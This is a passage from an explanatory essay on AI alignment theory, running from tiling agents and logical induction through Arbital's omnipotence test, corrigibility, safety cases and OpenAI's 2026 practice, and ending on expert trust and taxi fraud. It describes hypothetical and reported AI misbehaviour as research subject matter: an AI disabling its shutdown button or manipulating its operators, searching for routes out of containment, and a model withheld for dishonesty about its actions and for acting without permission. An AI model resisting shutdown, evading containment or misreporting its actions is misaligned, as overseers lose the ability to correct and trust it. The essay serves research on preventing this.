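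The simplest solution is to give the successor a weaker logic. Suppose the builder uses a logic S plus one extra axiom, that everything S proves is true. It can now approve a successor that uses only S, because that system is weaker than its own. A builder with ten layers of such axioms could approve ten generations, each with one layer fewer than the last. But this is a poor design for an agent whose purpose is to improve, because each successor could prove less than its parent, even if it ran on a faster computer, and the last could not approve a successor like itself.

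Researchers could try to avoid running out by using an endless series of systems, each of which proves that the next is sound. In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if every system in such a series includes ordinary arithmetic, each one proves something false about the counting numbers, though it may never produce a contradiction.

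The paradox is named for what an agent with such logic might do. Suppose its goal is for somebody to press a button, no matter when. The agent reasons that it can wait, because its successor will either press the button or prove that a later agent will. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button, even though each agent has a proof that somebody will.

Another technique, parametric polymorphism, avoids both problems. It adds an unspecified whole number κ to the logic, and replaces "whatever I prove is true" with roughly "whatever I prove about κ is true of κ − 1, provided κ is above zero". Here the agent must prove that somebody will press the button within κ steps, whatever κ is. Waiting uses up a step, which would leave none if κ were 1, so the agent has to press the button now. However, the builder's guarantee is always slightly weaker than the one its successor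 has proved, and it covers only an unspecified number of steps.

The post *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* says that this technique and a second one solve both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. Researchers still wanted more, though the post admits that they had not explained very well what that was. One remaining question was how an agent could trust its own reasoning when it regards itself as just another part of the physical world.

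Limiting the environment also helps. According to *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014), Soares and Fallenstein had already shown that some agents that rely on proofs can approve similar successors if they can prove certain basic facts about their environment. The paper then shows that some causal graphs, which are diagrams of which events influence which, are such environments. This might suit an agent that runs a dam and has a simple model of the river. An agent that deals with people would first need a model of them that it could prove things about.

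Engineers could also build an agent around a proof-checker that no version of the agent may alter, and allow the agent to take only the actions and make only the changes to itself that the checker has verified. The agent would never have to justify trusting the checker, because people would do that from outside, as mathematicians do with Lean's kernel. But the checker's axioms could never grow stronger, and it could confirm only properties that somebody had stated exactly.

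### Why not settle for being fairly sure?

A real agent would use probabilities for nearly everything, and Soares and Fallenstein accept that practical agents would eventually have to reason about smarter successors under uncertainty, not by formal logic alone. But they point out that people often use formal logic where they need extremely high reliability, as in autopilot software, and suggest that an agent may need something similar when it decides whether to build something smarter than itself. Small risks also add up over repeated rewrites. If each rewrite has a 1% chance of spoiling the agent's goal, the goal survives 100 rewrites only about 37% of the time. With a risk of one in 10,000, it survives 99% of the time. *Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 paper by Fallenstein and Soares, likewise aims to make an agent's reasoning about its future versions reliable even when those versions are far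 more intelligent.

Soares and Fallenstein wrote that many of the difficulties carried over to early probabilistic logics, but Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically. Both can be right, because much depends on what the agent claims about itself. An agent that says "whatever I am certain of is true" is close to the inconsistent system in Halbach's derivation, with certainty in place of proof. The claim "about 90% of the things to which I give 90% turn out to be true" is weaker, and an agent may be able to hold it without contradiction.

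Standard probability theory is hard to apply to mathematical facts. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a box containing a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. A reasoner may know exactly how the machine works and still not know where the ball will come out, because following every step would take too long. Standard probability theory can't represent this uncertainty because it assumes logical omniscience, so anyone who knows the machine must also know the chute. A builder who has read a successor's program but can't foresee what it will do is in the same position as this reasoner.

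### Logical induction

*Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, describes a method that works like a betting market to assign sensible probabilities to statements that nobody has yet had time to prove or refute.

1. Each mathematical statement has a share, which pays one dollar if the statement is true. Its price is the statement's current probability, so a price of 30 cents means 30%.
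2. A theorem-prover works in the background and proves more statements each day.
3. The traders are computer programs that buy and sell shares. They include every program that runs reasonably fast.
4. The prices must be such that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that a computer can set prices in this way. The fourth condition gives these prices many good properties. Suppose the market priced "the billionth digit of π is a 7", and similar statements about digits too distant to calculate in time, at 5 cents each. As far as anyone can tell, about a tenth of the digits are 7s, so a trader who kept buying would collect about 10 cents for every 5 it spent. The fourth condition means this can't go on for ever, so such prices must end up at about 10 cents.

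The market can also handle sentences like Halbach's G. One example is "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If its price were 40 cents, the sentence would be true, and traders could buy it and collect a dollar. If the price were 60 cents, it would be false, and traders could profit by selling. When a new sentence of this kind comes up every day, the prices get closer to 50 cents, until no trader can profit from the tiny remaining differences. The market never reaches a contradiction because its prices only have to be approximately right.

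The market also has a form of trust in its later prices. Suppose it now prices a statement at 40 cents. Given the information that next year, after much more computation, the price will be 80 cents or more, the market would raise today's price to at least about 80 cents. It can do this without information about which calculations will lead to the later price. This is close to Demski's idea of endorsement, in which Alice adopts Bob's belief once she learns what it is, except that here Alice and Bob are the same market at different times.

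These results fall well short of what a builder needs. They describe what happens in the long run and give no date by which the prices become good. The program that sets the prices is far too slow to use. The later self must be the same procedure with more time, but a builder may want to approve a different design. Finally, the trust covers the later self's beliefs, and an agent can use excellent beliefs to pursue a goal its builder would hate.

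Demski and colleagues deal with decisions as well as beliefs. They ask under which conditions an agent that chooses whatever has the highest expected value would keep its own way of deciding. Their results cover several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have picked before it learned what situation it was in. They describe these results as sketches of basic cases, so the results are far from a method for approving a real system.

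### Estimators that cannot predict their own errors

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has looked for something between a proof and a guess, which it calls a heuristic estimator. The estimator, so far hypothetical, would take a precisely defined quantity and a list of arguments about it, and produce a best estimate from those arguments alone.

ARC gives the example of adding up the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. With no arguments, the best estimate is 90, because there are twenty digits and the average digit is 4.5. A calculation showing that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. A second calculation, showing that the next digit is 4, brings it back to 90.

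A good estimator should not be able to predict the direction of its own errors. If it could predict that its estimate of 90 was probably too low, it should already have raised it. ARC calls this the principle of unpredictable errors. One way to write it is that, given some of the arguments, the estimator's estimate of what it would output after receiving all of them should equal its current output. With only the first digit known, it expects its estimate after the second digit to be 90.5 on average, though the actual figure will probably be a little higher or lower. This resembles the logical inductor's trust in its future estimates.

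Stating the principle correctly has proved hard. ARC found drawbacks in that version because it applies the estimator to its own output. ARC then tried requiring the errors to average zero over a range of problems, but this ran into trouble on two test cases, even with small, simple sets of arguments. It rejected this version too and left the question open.

Heuristic estimators would matter most for failures too rare to find by testing. Suppose a network does something catastrophic on one input in a billion. Testers who try a million random inputs have about a 0.1% chance of seeing it, but if the network handles a billion requests a day, it will happen about once a day. An estimator could in principle use the network's internal structure to estimate the failure's probability. ARC thinks formal proofs of precise results about large networks are out of reach, but that shorter arguments might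 exist if they don't have to provide certainty.

It also hopes to detect inputs on which a network gives a good answer for an unusual reason. The estimator would receive an explanation of why the network does well on its training data. It would flag a new input if that explanation did not also account for the network's good answer. People would not have to understand the explanation, just as they can check a proof with Lean's kernel without following it.

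### Do current AI systems make the puzzles less pressing?

Much of this work was about an AI written as a readable program that would improve its own code. Today's leading systems are neural networks, whose weights nobody can read as a program. Some agent theory researchers have concluded that the Löbian obstacle matters less than it once seemed.

They argue that an AI engineer would struggle to improve itself by editing its own weights, so it would probably train a new network, as people do now. It would then face the alignment problem that people already face, where the main difficulty is much like ordinary scientific uncertainty rather than a problem of logic. Anyone can run a network on a given input to see what it does, but people don't know which inputs it will meet or how it will respond to all of them. A neuroscientist with more brain data than she can process in time is, for practical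 purposes, in the same position as one whose instruments are too coarse. On this view, if people manage to align the first AI engineer that is more capable than they are, it should be able to align the next one by similar means.

Supporters accept that the argument depends on that first success. It also assumes that methods that worked once will keep working as the systems become more capable. If those methods leave small errors, the arithmetic of repeated rewrites also applies to repeated training. An AI whose goal is slightly wrong may also judge a successor by that goal and see nothing to correct.

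Another reply is that an AI might one day write its successor as a readable program, which would bring back the old puzzles. Supporters of the argument answer that an aligned AI would have no reason to do this before it was safe, and that people would prefer a misaligned AI not to know how to pass on its goals.

Demski and Garrabrant define the underlying problem more broadly as robust delegation, which arises whether an agent learns over time, improves itself or builds a powerful tool. Both the builder and the successor seem to have all the power, the builder because it decides what to make and the successor because it is much more intelligent. People who train a network are builders in this sense. The case against urgency is convincing about Löb's theorem, which limits agents that demand proofs, since nobody has such proofs about large networks anyway. It is therefore much weaker on the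 wider question of what would justify trusting a more capable successor.

### What is missing for a trained neural network

The tiling proofs start from the fact that the successor's program takes an action only after proving that the action is safe. The dam controller's programmers could point to the line of code that enforces this, but nobody can do that for a trained network. The network's developers also have no exact statement of its goal, like "the reservoir never overflows" in the dam example, so they can't even write down the theorem they would want to prove.

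Logical induction doesn't solve this problem, because it justifies trust only in a later version of the same market, and a newly trained network may reason differently from the one it replaces. ARC's approach starts from the network's own weights, but it needs an estimator that nobody has built yet. When approving a network, developers therefore still rely mainly on tests, which cover only the inputs tried.

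Developers can prove things about the ordinary code around a neural network, such as a filter that lets through only legal chess moves, but a proof about the filter doesn't show whether the network is choosing moves in order to win.

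## The omnipotence test and the non-adversarial principle

Programmers can limit a chess program to legal moves, but they can't make an AI in the open world safe by blocking every harmful action, because it may have options that nobody has thought of. Arbital proposes two design rules for this situation. An AI passes the omnipotence test if it would still be safe if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome. Under the non-adversarial principle, engineers should design an AI so that it and its operators never come into conflict.

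### Why blocking every route is not enough

Suppose an AI's operators want to keep it off the Internet, and they try to close every route it could use to get there.

1. They can close only the routes they have thought of.
2. The AI is more capable than they are and acts in a rich domain, so it may find a route they missed.
3. They therefore can't be confident of holding back an AI that is looking for a way out.
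4. So its safety should depend on its not using a route even if it had one.

Suppose there are 200 possible routes and the operators close each one with 99% reliability. The chance that they have closed them all is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. An AI that tries every route will get through about 87% of the time, while an AI that isn't looking for a route will probably never notice one that was left open.

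The fourth step doesn't follow from uncertainty alone, because the operators could instead decide not to build the AI, or confine it to a domain with a complete list of options, such as moves on a chessboard. The step is meant for people who want an AI that acts in the open world. The operators no longer need to know the AI's options, but they need to know what it would do with any option it had, which depends on its goal.

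### The omnipotence test

Arbital's page *Omnipotence test for AI safety* counts an AI as safe if, given unlimited power, it would remain aligned or at least fail without causing a catastrophe. If designers can foresee that such power would make the AI destructive, they should treat this as a bug, even if the AI will never have that power.

Arbital compares this to rocket software. Suppose NASA found that an alignment of four planets would crash a rocket's program and make the engines explode. The engineers would fix the bug even if the next alignment were a hundred years away. A program that fails in this case is handling some more general case wrongly, and the same mistake could appear under other conditions that nobody has checked.

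Suppose the dam controller's only tool is a spillway near the top of the dam. It is useful because it can release only excess water. If it could bring about any outcome, it might remove the dam, since a reservoir that doesn't exist can't overflow. Nobody will give it that power, but the test shows that its designers left the town's water supply out of its goal. The omission would matter as soon as somebody connected the AI to the valves at the bottom, because it could then drain the reservoir.

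Arbital accepts that no design may be able to use unlimited power well, or even safely, but an AI could still pass the omnipotence test by detecting that something very strange had happened and suspending itself.

### An AI that pauses itself

Arbital compares two ways of dealing with an AI whose abilities might grow suddenly. Programmers could watch for unexpected gains and press a pause button, or the AI could pause itself whenever it gains a new ability and wait for the programmers to approve its use.

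Unlike the second design, the first depends on a guess about how fast the AI will improve. If an ability doubles every month, it will grow by about 2% between daily checks. If it doubles every hour, it will grow nearly 17-million-fold. The programmers may have good reason to expect slow growth, especially if the AI has never improved sharply within a day, but if they are wrong, the button won't help them.

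The second design's weakness is that the AI must detect its own gains, and its designers must decide what counts as a gain. If the AI paused for every new fact, it would never finish anything, but if it ignored small gains, it could miss their combined effect. So the designers still have to guess, though a wrong guess about speed is no longer fatal.

### Approved plans and forbidden plans

Designers can also control an AI's plans by forbidding the bad ones or by allowing only approved ones. Suppose a household robot's owner forbids it to use the stove or open the front door, and then has a gas fireplace installed. Nothing forbids the robot to light the fireplace. If the owner had instead approved only vacuuming and loading the dishwasher, the robot would not light the fireplace until she approved that too.

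Arbital calls the second approach conservative planning, because the AI has to generalise cautiously from what people have approved. A robot allowed to vacuum the hall and the kitchen can reasonably conclude that it may also vacuum the bedroom, but it should not conclude that it may do anything that makes the house tidier, since that could include throwing out whatever is on the floor.

The drawback is that even useful options have to wait for approval. The descriptions of approved plans must also be narrow, because "write to the supplier" covers every message that anyone could write, including harmful ones.

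### The non-adversarial principle

The omnipotence test is a special case of Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*. If an AI has an off switch, engineers should first ask how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only later how to guard it. If the AI isn't ready to act on the Internet, they should try to build one that wouldn't act there even if connected.

The argument is that everything an AI computes results from what people set in motion, so if part of that computation looks for ways to outwit them, they are running a search they hope will fail. Arbital compares this to building a toaster with a tiny refrigerator inside to cool the toast. Even if the search finds nothing, it wastes computing power, and people can't be sure that a smarter system will find nothing.

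Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* sorts safety measures into those three groups. Directing and limiting keep a harmful search from running at all.

| Approach | If the AI suddenly gets Internet access | Its shutdown button |
|---|---|---|
| Directing: the AI aims at the right things | It uses the access to do good | It wants the button to work and leaves the decision to people |
| Limiting: the AI doesn't think or act where its goals are not yet reliable | It does nothing with the access until programmers approve | It makes no plans about the button |
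| Opposing: people try to stop an AI that would do wrong if it could | They had hoped that it would never get access | They pull a lever that cuts off the electricity |

Directing an AI is more ambitious than limiting it, because a directed AI must understand which outcomes are good, while a limited AI only has to recognise when it is outside the area its programmers have approved.

### Barriers as a second line of defence

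Both rules allow barriers. In *Niceness is the first line of defense*, a short entry from January 2017, Yudkowsky wrote that engineers should first design the AI as if no barriers existed, so that it doesn't want to hurt anyone however powerful it becomes. They should then assume that this has failed and add whatever barriers they can. A month later, in *The AI must tolerate your safety measures*, he added that for every barrier, they should ask how to keep it from turning the AI against its programmers.

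Arbital compares precautions against an AI to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor. Engineers build the shell in case the core melts down, but they don't run the plant expecting a meltdown. Similarly, developers should keep an AI under development disconnected from the Internet, but if it tries to escape, they should be shocked and find out which of their assumptions was wrong.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that an AI will try to escape and a 30% chance that the barriers will fail if it does. The chance of an escape is then 0.6%. If people instead built an AI that they expected to try to escape, the chance would be 30%.

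The 30% is also the less reliable figure. A melting core doesn't look for cracks in the shell, so engineers can calculate the pressure the shell must withstand and build it accordingly, but a barrier around an agent becomes less effective as the agent becomes more capable. This supports Arbital's order better than the comparison itself does.

### The shutdown button

The hardest part of the non-adversarial principle is getting an AI to accept correction, which researchers call corrigibility. The standard test case is a button that shuts the AI down. According to Arbital, the AI has to want the button to exist and want pressing it to cause an orderly shutdown and nothing else. It also has to want the button to reflect the operators' decisions, without wanting to influence those decisions.

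Most goals conflict with these requirements because, in Arbital's words, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose an AI gets one point if the coffee arrives, and there is a 10% chance that somebody will press its shutdown button first. It will score 0.9 on average if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it disables it. An AI that chooses whatever scores highest will therefore disable the button, even though it has no fear of being switched off.

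Each simple fix moves the problem somewhere else.

- **A point for having a button.** The AI keeps the button and prevents anyone from pressing it. This scores 2 on average, while leaving people free to press it scores 1.9.
- **A point for the button being pressed whenever people want it pressed.** The AI now does best if nobody ever wants to press it, so it tries to influence what people want.
- **A point for shutting down once somebody presses the button.** The AI sets up a second program to fetch the coffee after it has shut down.
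- **No knowledge of the button.** An AI that is good at explaining what it observes will probably infer that something keeps stopping it, because the best explanation of the facts includes a button.

Corrigibility researchers have also tried to make the AI indifferent to shutdown by giving it as many points for shutting down as it would have earned for the coffee. It would then score 1 whether or not somebody pressed the button, so it would have no reason to interfere. But the balance has to be exact. If shutdown were worth 1.1 points, the AI would do better by getting somebody to press the button, and at 0.9 it would resist. Even with an exact balance, the AI would have no reason to keep the button working, so it wouldn't give up a hundredth of a point to repair a broken wire or to build a button into a successor.

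Arbital says the non-adversarial principle is difficult to follow because one search can contain another. For example, a good enough search for ways to fetch coffee will also find ways to avoid being shut down. Arbital describes how to follow the principle as a major open problem.

These examples all assume an agent that picks whichever option scores highest. People don't know how closely a trained neural network fits that description, because training on a score doesn't necessarily produce a system that pursues a high score. The shutdown problem is therefore a warning about what could happen, but weaker evidence about what current systems do.

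### Does any training method produce such an AI?

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that anyone can yet build an AI that follows these rules. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, he said that even getting a powerful AI that almost certainly won't kill everyone was "an overly large ask" with existing techniques.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, answered the list in June 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed with much of it. He thought there was probably no reward people could use in training that they would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to pursue as hard as possible, and that no current plan was very likely to work without a lot of changes. He also agreed that people would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control of extremely powerful unaligned systems running on a server farm.

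They disagree about whether an AI's good behaviour has to survive a sudden jump in power. Christiano thinks no foreseeable way of building AI would require this, because developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases. He is most optimistic about methods in which the reward gets smarter along with the AI. He compares training to animal breeding. He thinks that if people bred humans for friendliness and for accepting correction, the result would probably be friendly across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, it might not break down until far beyond current human ability.

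Christiano also doubts that past failures are strong evidence that corrigibility is hard to formalize. Yudkowsky's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried and failed to find a formula for it, but Christiano argues that society has spent very little effort on the problem and that most established fields regularly solve problems the institute could not.

Christiano's case depends on progress being gradual. In the discussion of *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, one commenter accepts gradual improvement up to AI that can do research by itself, but expects a jump to superintelligence afterwards unless somebody interrupts it. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reports that Christiano now gives a slow transition only a 40% chance, by which he means that the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. That commenter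 still thought Christiano's predictions had been somewhat better than Yudkowsky's. If Christiano is right about gradual training, an AI might never face anything like the omnipotence test, and failing it would matter much less. If he is wrong, the AI's first large jump in power would be close to a real version of the test.

### A test that nobody can run

Nobody can make an AI omnipotent and watch what it does. But the omnipotence test is a question about the design, so some programs don't need an experiment. The dam controller's programmers could answer the question by reading the goal they wrote. Developers of a trained network can't do this, because the network has no written goal.

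Arbital treats a lack of assured reliability as a flaw in itself, so every current network fails by its standard. This makes the test a poor guide for a developer choosing between two networks. She can give each a little more power than usual in a simulation and compare the results, but they won't show how either would behave with far more power or outside a simulation. Christiano thinks people can still learn a lot this way and that experiments on small models of alignment failure provide useful feedback, though nothing forces developers to solve the problem before they build powerful systems.

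A commenter on Arbital, probably Christiano since another reader calls him Paul, asked whether an AI made of many parts must stay safe as a whole even if one part became omniscient and the others did not. He thought this would be nice to have but very ambitious, and he didn't expect large gaps between the parts to go unnoticed. He added that designers could say fairly precisely how large a gap was safe.

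The reply was that designers who know of such a limit should have the system check for it, and hold back the stronger part or suspend everything if the gap becomes too wide. This is a reasonable answer when the limit can be stated, but it doesn't help if the strong part can hide its lead from the weak one. Engels and colleagues found that weaker models became worse at overseeing stronger ones as the gap between them grew.

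### Would people pass?

Few people would trust a neighbour, or themselves, with unlimited power. In September 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, similarly warned that the results could be "extremely dystopian" if one person or company used a very powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. If ordinary decent people would fail the omnipotence test, it may be too much to expect a machine to pass it.

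In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses how humans would behave if they were vastly more intelligent. He recalls an interview in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer by very slow aliens whose society did things he found appalling. This resembles Vinge's story of a prisoner with slow-thinking masters. Yudkowsky accepted that Fridman was nice and wouldn't slaughter all the aliens to escape, and Fridman eventually agreed. That suggests some people would avoid the worst outcome, but it is only the two men's prediction about Fridman.

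A reader of *What is it to solve the alignment problem* pointed out that people can usually trust each other without knowing where their values would ultimately lead, because they rarely put one another into radically new situations. An AI whose abilities are growing quickly faces such situations much of the time. Society also relies on courts, rivals and the fact that nobody is much stronger than everyone else together. These checks would be weaker against a system whose options people can't list.

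An omnipotent person could also pass the test without being a saint if she did nothing until other people had agreed on what she should do, much as Arbital's AI suspends itself. The test mainly requires restraint, though powerful people often find that difficult too.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith criticizes a central argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He describes safety as control over both an AI's motivations and its options, so its motives only have to be good enough for the options it has, not for unlimited power. But developers then need a reliable way to find out what those options are.

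### Measuring what current systems can do

For several years developers could answer that question by testing. A bridge only has to carry the heaviest traffic it will meet, plus a margin, not infinite weight. Safety cases allow the same kind of argument for AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

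In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues described four kinds of argument for an AI's safety: that it is completely unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls are strong enough to stop it, that it is trustworthy although it could do harm, and that credible AI advisers judge it safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers could argue that the systems of that time were unable to cause a catastrophe. For much more dangerous systems, developers would have to show that safeguards worked or that the AI would not use its abilities to cause catastrophic harm. Only the claim that the AI would not use its abilities this way comes close to the omnipotence test, and it covers only the abilities the AI has.

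By September 2026 the argument from inability had already failed in cybersecurity, since OpenAI's *Safety Systems* page lists an overview of GPT-6 Astra's "critical cybersecurity capabilities". Tests can also miss new kinds of failure. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks produced failures that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited access. This worked because the failures were small enough to learn from.

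### How OpenAI argues in 2026

Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI writes a safety case before each training run it expects to significantly improve a model's abilities. On 29 September, the company published its guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines combine three kinds of protection. Alignment training is meant to keep a model from learning to act against its developers' intentions, containment restricts what it can reach, and monitoring is meant to catch bad actions in time to stop them. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, but not later use of the model. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

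OpenAI, like Yudkowsky, called alignment training the first line of defence. But its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, explains that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment, so it relies heavily on security and isolation while it trains and tests models. OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face attack in July had shown that isolation alone should not be trusted to contain highly capable models. Alignment is supposed to provide more of the protection later, when models have wider access.

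Yudkowsky's reactor engineers would not start up a core of unknown design inside a shell and hope to improve the core while it ran. OpenAI could reply that a network has no goals to assess until it is trained, so developers can't postpone the risk until the design is finished. This is a real difference from a reactor, but it also means that developers are relying on the second line of defence to do the first line's job when they know least about the model.

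The company also has its strongest models try to break out of its test systems so that engineers can find gaps. If the models are doing what the engineers asked and will report what they find, nobody minds the search succeeding, so Arbital would class it as directing rather than as the kind of search the non-adversarial principle rules out. The exercise needs models that are already reliable enough to stop when they have found a gap.

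Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argued that no single brilliant idea will solve AI safety, so safety measures should be layered. But layers help much less if they fail together, as a model and the copy that checks its work might. Three layers that each fail 10% of the time independently will all fail once in a thousand cases. If half of each layer's failures come from the same cause, such as a model clever enough to defeat them all, all three will fail in about one case in twenty.

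The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, called OpenAI's guidelines a good list but didn't think that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried about relying on a list of risks, which is the weakness the omnipotence test is meant to expose. He also wanted OpenAI to count an incident from the moment a model intends or attempts something harmful, even if a barrier stops it. Under the non-adversarial principle, a blocked attempt is already a failure, and a company that counts only successful attempts will learn too late that its first line of defence has failed.

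OpenAI does sometimes act on the first line. It cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found the model less honest about its own actions than GPT-6 Astra and more willing to go ahead without permission. Outside assessors from Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, are also to examine four claims about OpenAI's models, which Mowshowitz lists in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Three are that training didn't encourage the models to try to subvert their developers, that demanding tests don't provoke them to try, and that they haven't tried in internal use. The fourth is that people could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

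On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities until developers have shown that their safeguards are good enough. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported their warning that even an AI designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. Such a limit fits Arbital's rules as a second line of defence, but a design that was safe only below the limit would fail the omnipotence test. OpenAI suggested using a model's perplexity on text, along with other evaluations, to set common thresholds. Lower perplexity may indicate that a model has become stronger overall, but not which new options it has gained.

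## What relying on human experts shows

People already rely on agents who are far more capable than they are in a particular domain. Patients can't predict each cut their surgeon will make, airline passengers don't know which switch the pilot will press next, and few clients could have written their lawyer's argument to the court. These examples support an argument that Vingean uncertainty is manageable. They also count against the idea, suggested by a limit on how far AI may surpass people, that a wide gap in ability is dangerous in itself.

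1. People have long handed important decisions to experts.
2. They could not predict the experts' choices, and often could not judge them afterwards either.
3. The results have mostly been good, and much better than if people had accepted only the choices they understood.
4. So people can safely rely on agents whose choices they can't predict.

The examples show that unpredictability alone does not make an agent unmanageable. But the fourth step applies to AI only if whatever made the experts reliable would also make AI reliable.

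### Trusting without the expert's reasons

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig observed that he believes many things for which he has no evidence. According to *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (Almassi, 2007), Hardwig could imagine collecting the evidence for some of these beliefs, but the world is too large, and his time and intellect too limited, to do so for all of them. Hardwig concluded that a layperson's trust in an expert is blind, but he thought the layperson could still gain knowledge this way.

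The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued in *Experts* (2001) that a novice's trust in an expert need not be blind. She may not have the expert's reasons for a conclusion, but she may have reasons to think they are good. The club player, for example, trusts Deep Blue's queen sacrifice because of the program's record.

Goldman imagines a novice who must choose which of two disagreeing experts to believe without time to become an expert herself. He lists five kinds of evidence she could use: the two experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, other experts' opinions of the two (including the two experts' degrees and licences), any interests or biases the two have, and their track records.

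A novice can't check most of an expert's argument, but she can still follow the course of a debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, Goldman counts that as some evidence that the first knows more. He warns that quick, smooth replies prove little, since a well-coached witness can give them without knowing much.

Experts' interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

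He thinks track records may be the best evidence, although it isn't obvious how a novice could check an expert's past answers. He points out that some questions are hard to answer at first but easy later. In 2000, only someone with special training could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. On that day, anybody in Santa Fe will be able to tell. A novice can therefore check experts' answers to questions that events have settled, just as a spectator can check her belief in Kasparov's strength against his results.

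### Counting the experts who agree

A second opinion is useful only if the second expert could have disagreed. Suppose a patient thinks there is a 50% chance that she needs an operation. Her doctor recommends the operation to 80% of patients who need it and to 20% of those who don't. If he recommends it to her, the odds that she needs it become 4 to 1 (80% / 20%), a probability of 80%.

How much a second doctor's agreement adds to the evidence for the first doctor's opinion depends on how often he would agree when the first doctor is right and how often he would agree when the first doctor is wrong.

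| Second doctor | Agrees if the first is right | Agrees if the first is wrong | Chance that she needs the operation, once both recommend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges independently | 80% | 20% | 94% |
| Trained with the first and shares some of his mistakes | 90% | 60% | 86% |
| Copies the first | 100% | 100% | 80% |

Goldman illustrates the point in the last row with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even a thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. The same is true of a follower who agrees only 40% of the time, if he agrees at that rate whether the guru is right or wrong.

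In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but he disputes the general principle and says that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement could add some evidence if, for example, he had chosen his guru carefully from several, because his choice would be evidence about the guru.

### Services that buyers cannot judge

Track records work when the client can eventually see whether the expert was right, but for many services she never can. A driver whose mechanic has replaced her brakes knows that the car stops, but not whether the old brakes would have lasted another two years. Economists call such services credence goods. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, define them as goods and services where an expert knows more than the buyer about the quality she needs. A dishonest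 seller can provide more than she needs, provide less, or charge for something he never provided.

Prices can remove some of the temptation. Suppose cleaning the brakes costs the mechanic €50 and replacing them costs him €200. If he charges €100 for cleaning and €300 for replacement, he makes €50 on one job and €100 on the other, so he earns more by recommending replacement to everyone. If he charges €120 and €270, he makes €70 either way and loses nothing by being honest. But the customer must be able to tell which job he did. Otherwise he could clean the brakes, charge for replacing them and make €220. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that she may be able to check by inspecting the old part.

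Liability gives the mechanic a different reason to be honest. Suppose he charges a flat €220 for working brakes and must fix them at his own expense if they fail. He then makes the most money by choosing the cheapest repair that will last, so he has no reason to replace good brakes. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter include liability among the conditions that the 2006 paper studied. A later survey by Balafoutas (2020) also covers reputation, competition between experts and second opinions.

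These arrangements let a customer who knows nothing about brakes get honest service, but they often fail in practice. An early version of *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2011) cites a US Department of Transportation estimate that more than half of spending on car repairs went on unnecessary work. It also cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than doctors and their families. Some of the extra work may have come from caution rather than fraud. Either way, the third step of the argument from experts needs a qualification, because a customer who paid for repairs she didn't need may well think nothing went wrong.

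### Taxis in Athens

Taxi rides are easier to study than surgery because an outsider can work out the best route. In *Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013), five experimenters took 348 taxis on 16 routes around Athens. They worked in groups of three, travelling between the same two points and setting off at almost the same time so that they met similar traffic. Hidden satellite trackers recorded each route, which let the researchers calculate the correct fare.

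| Passenger | What he told the driver | Detours | Rides with an inflated bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | The destination, in Greek | Rare | About 5% |
| Greek visitor | The destination, in Greek, and that he didn't know the city | About twice as long on average | About 5% |
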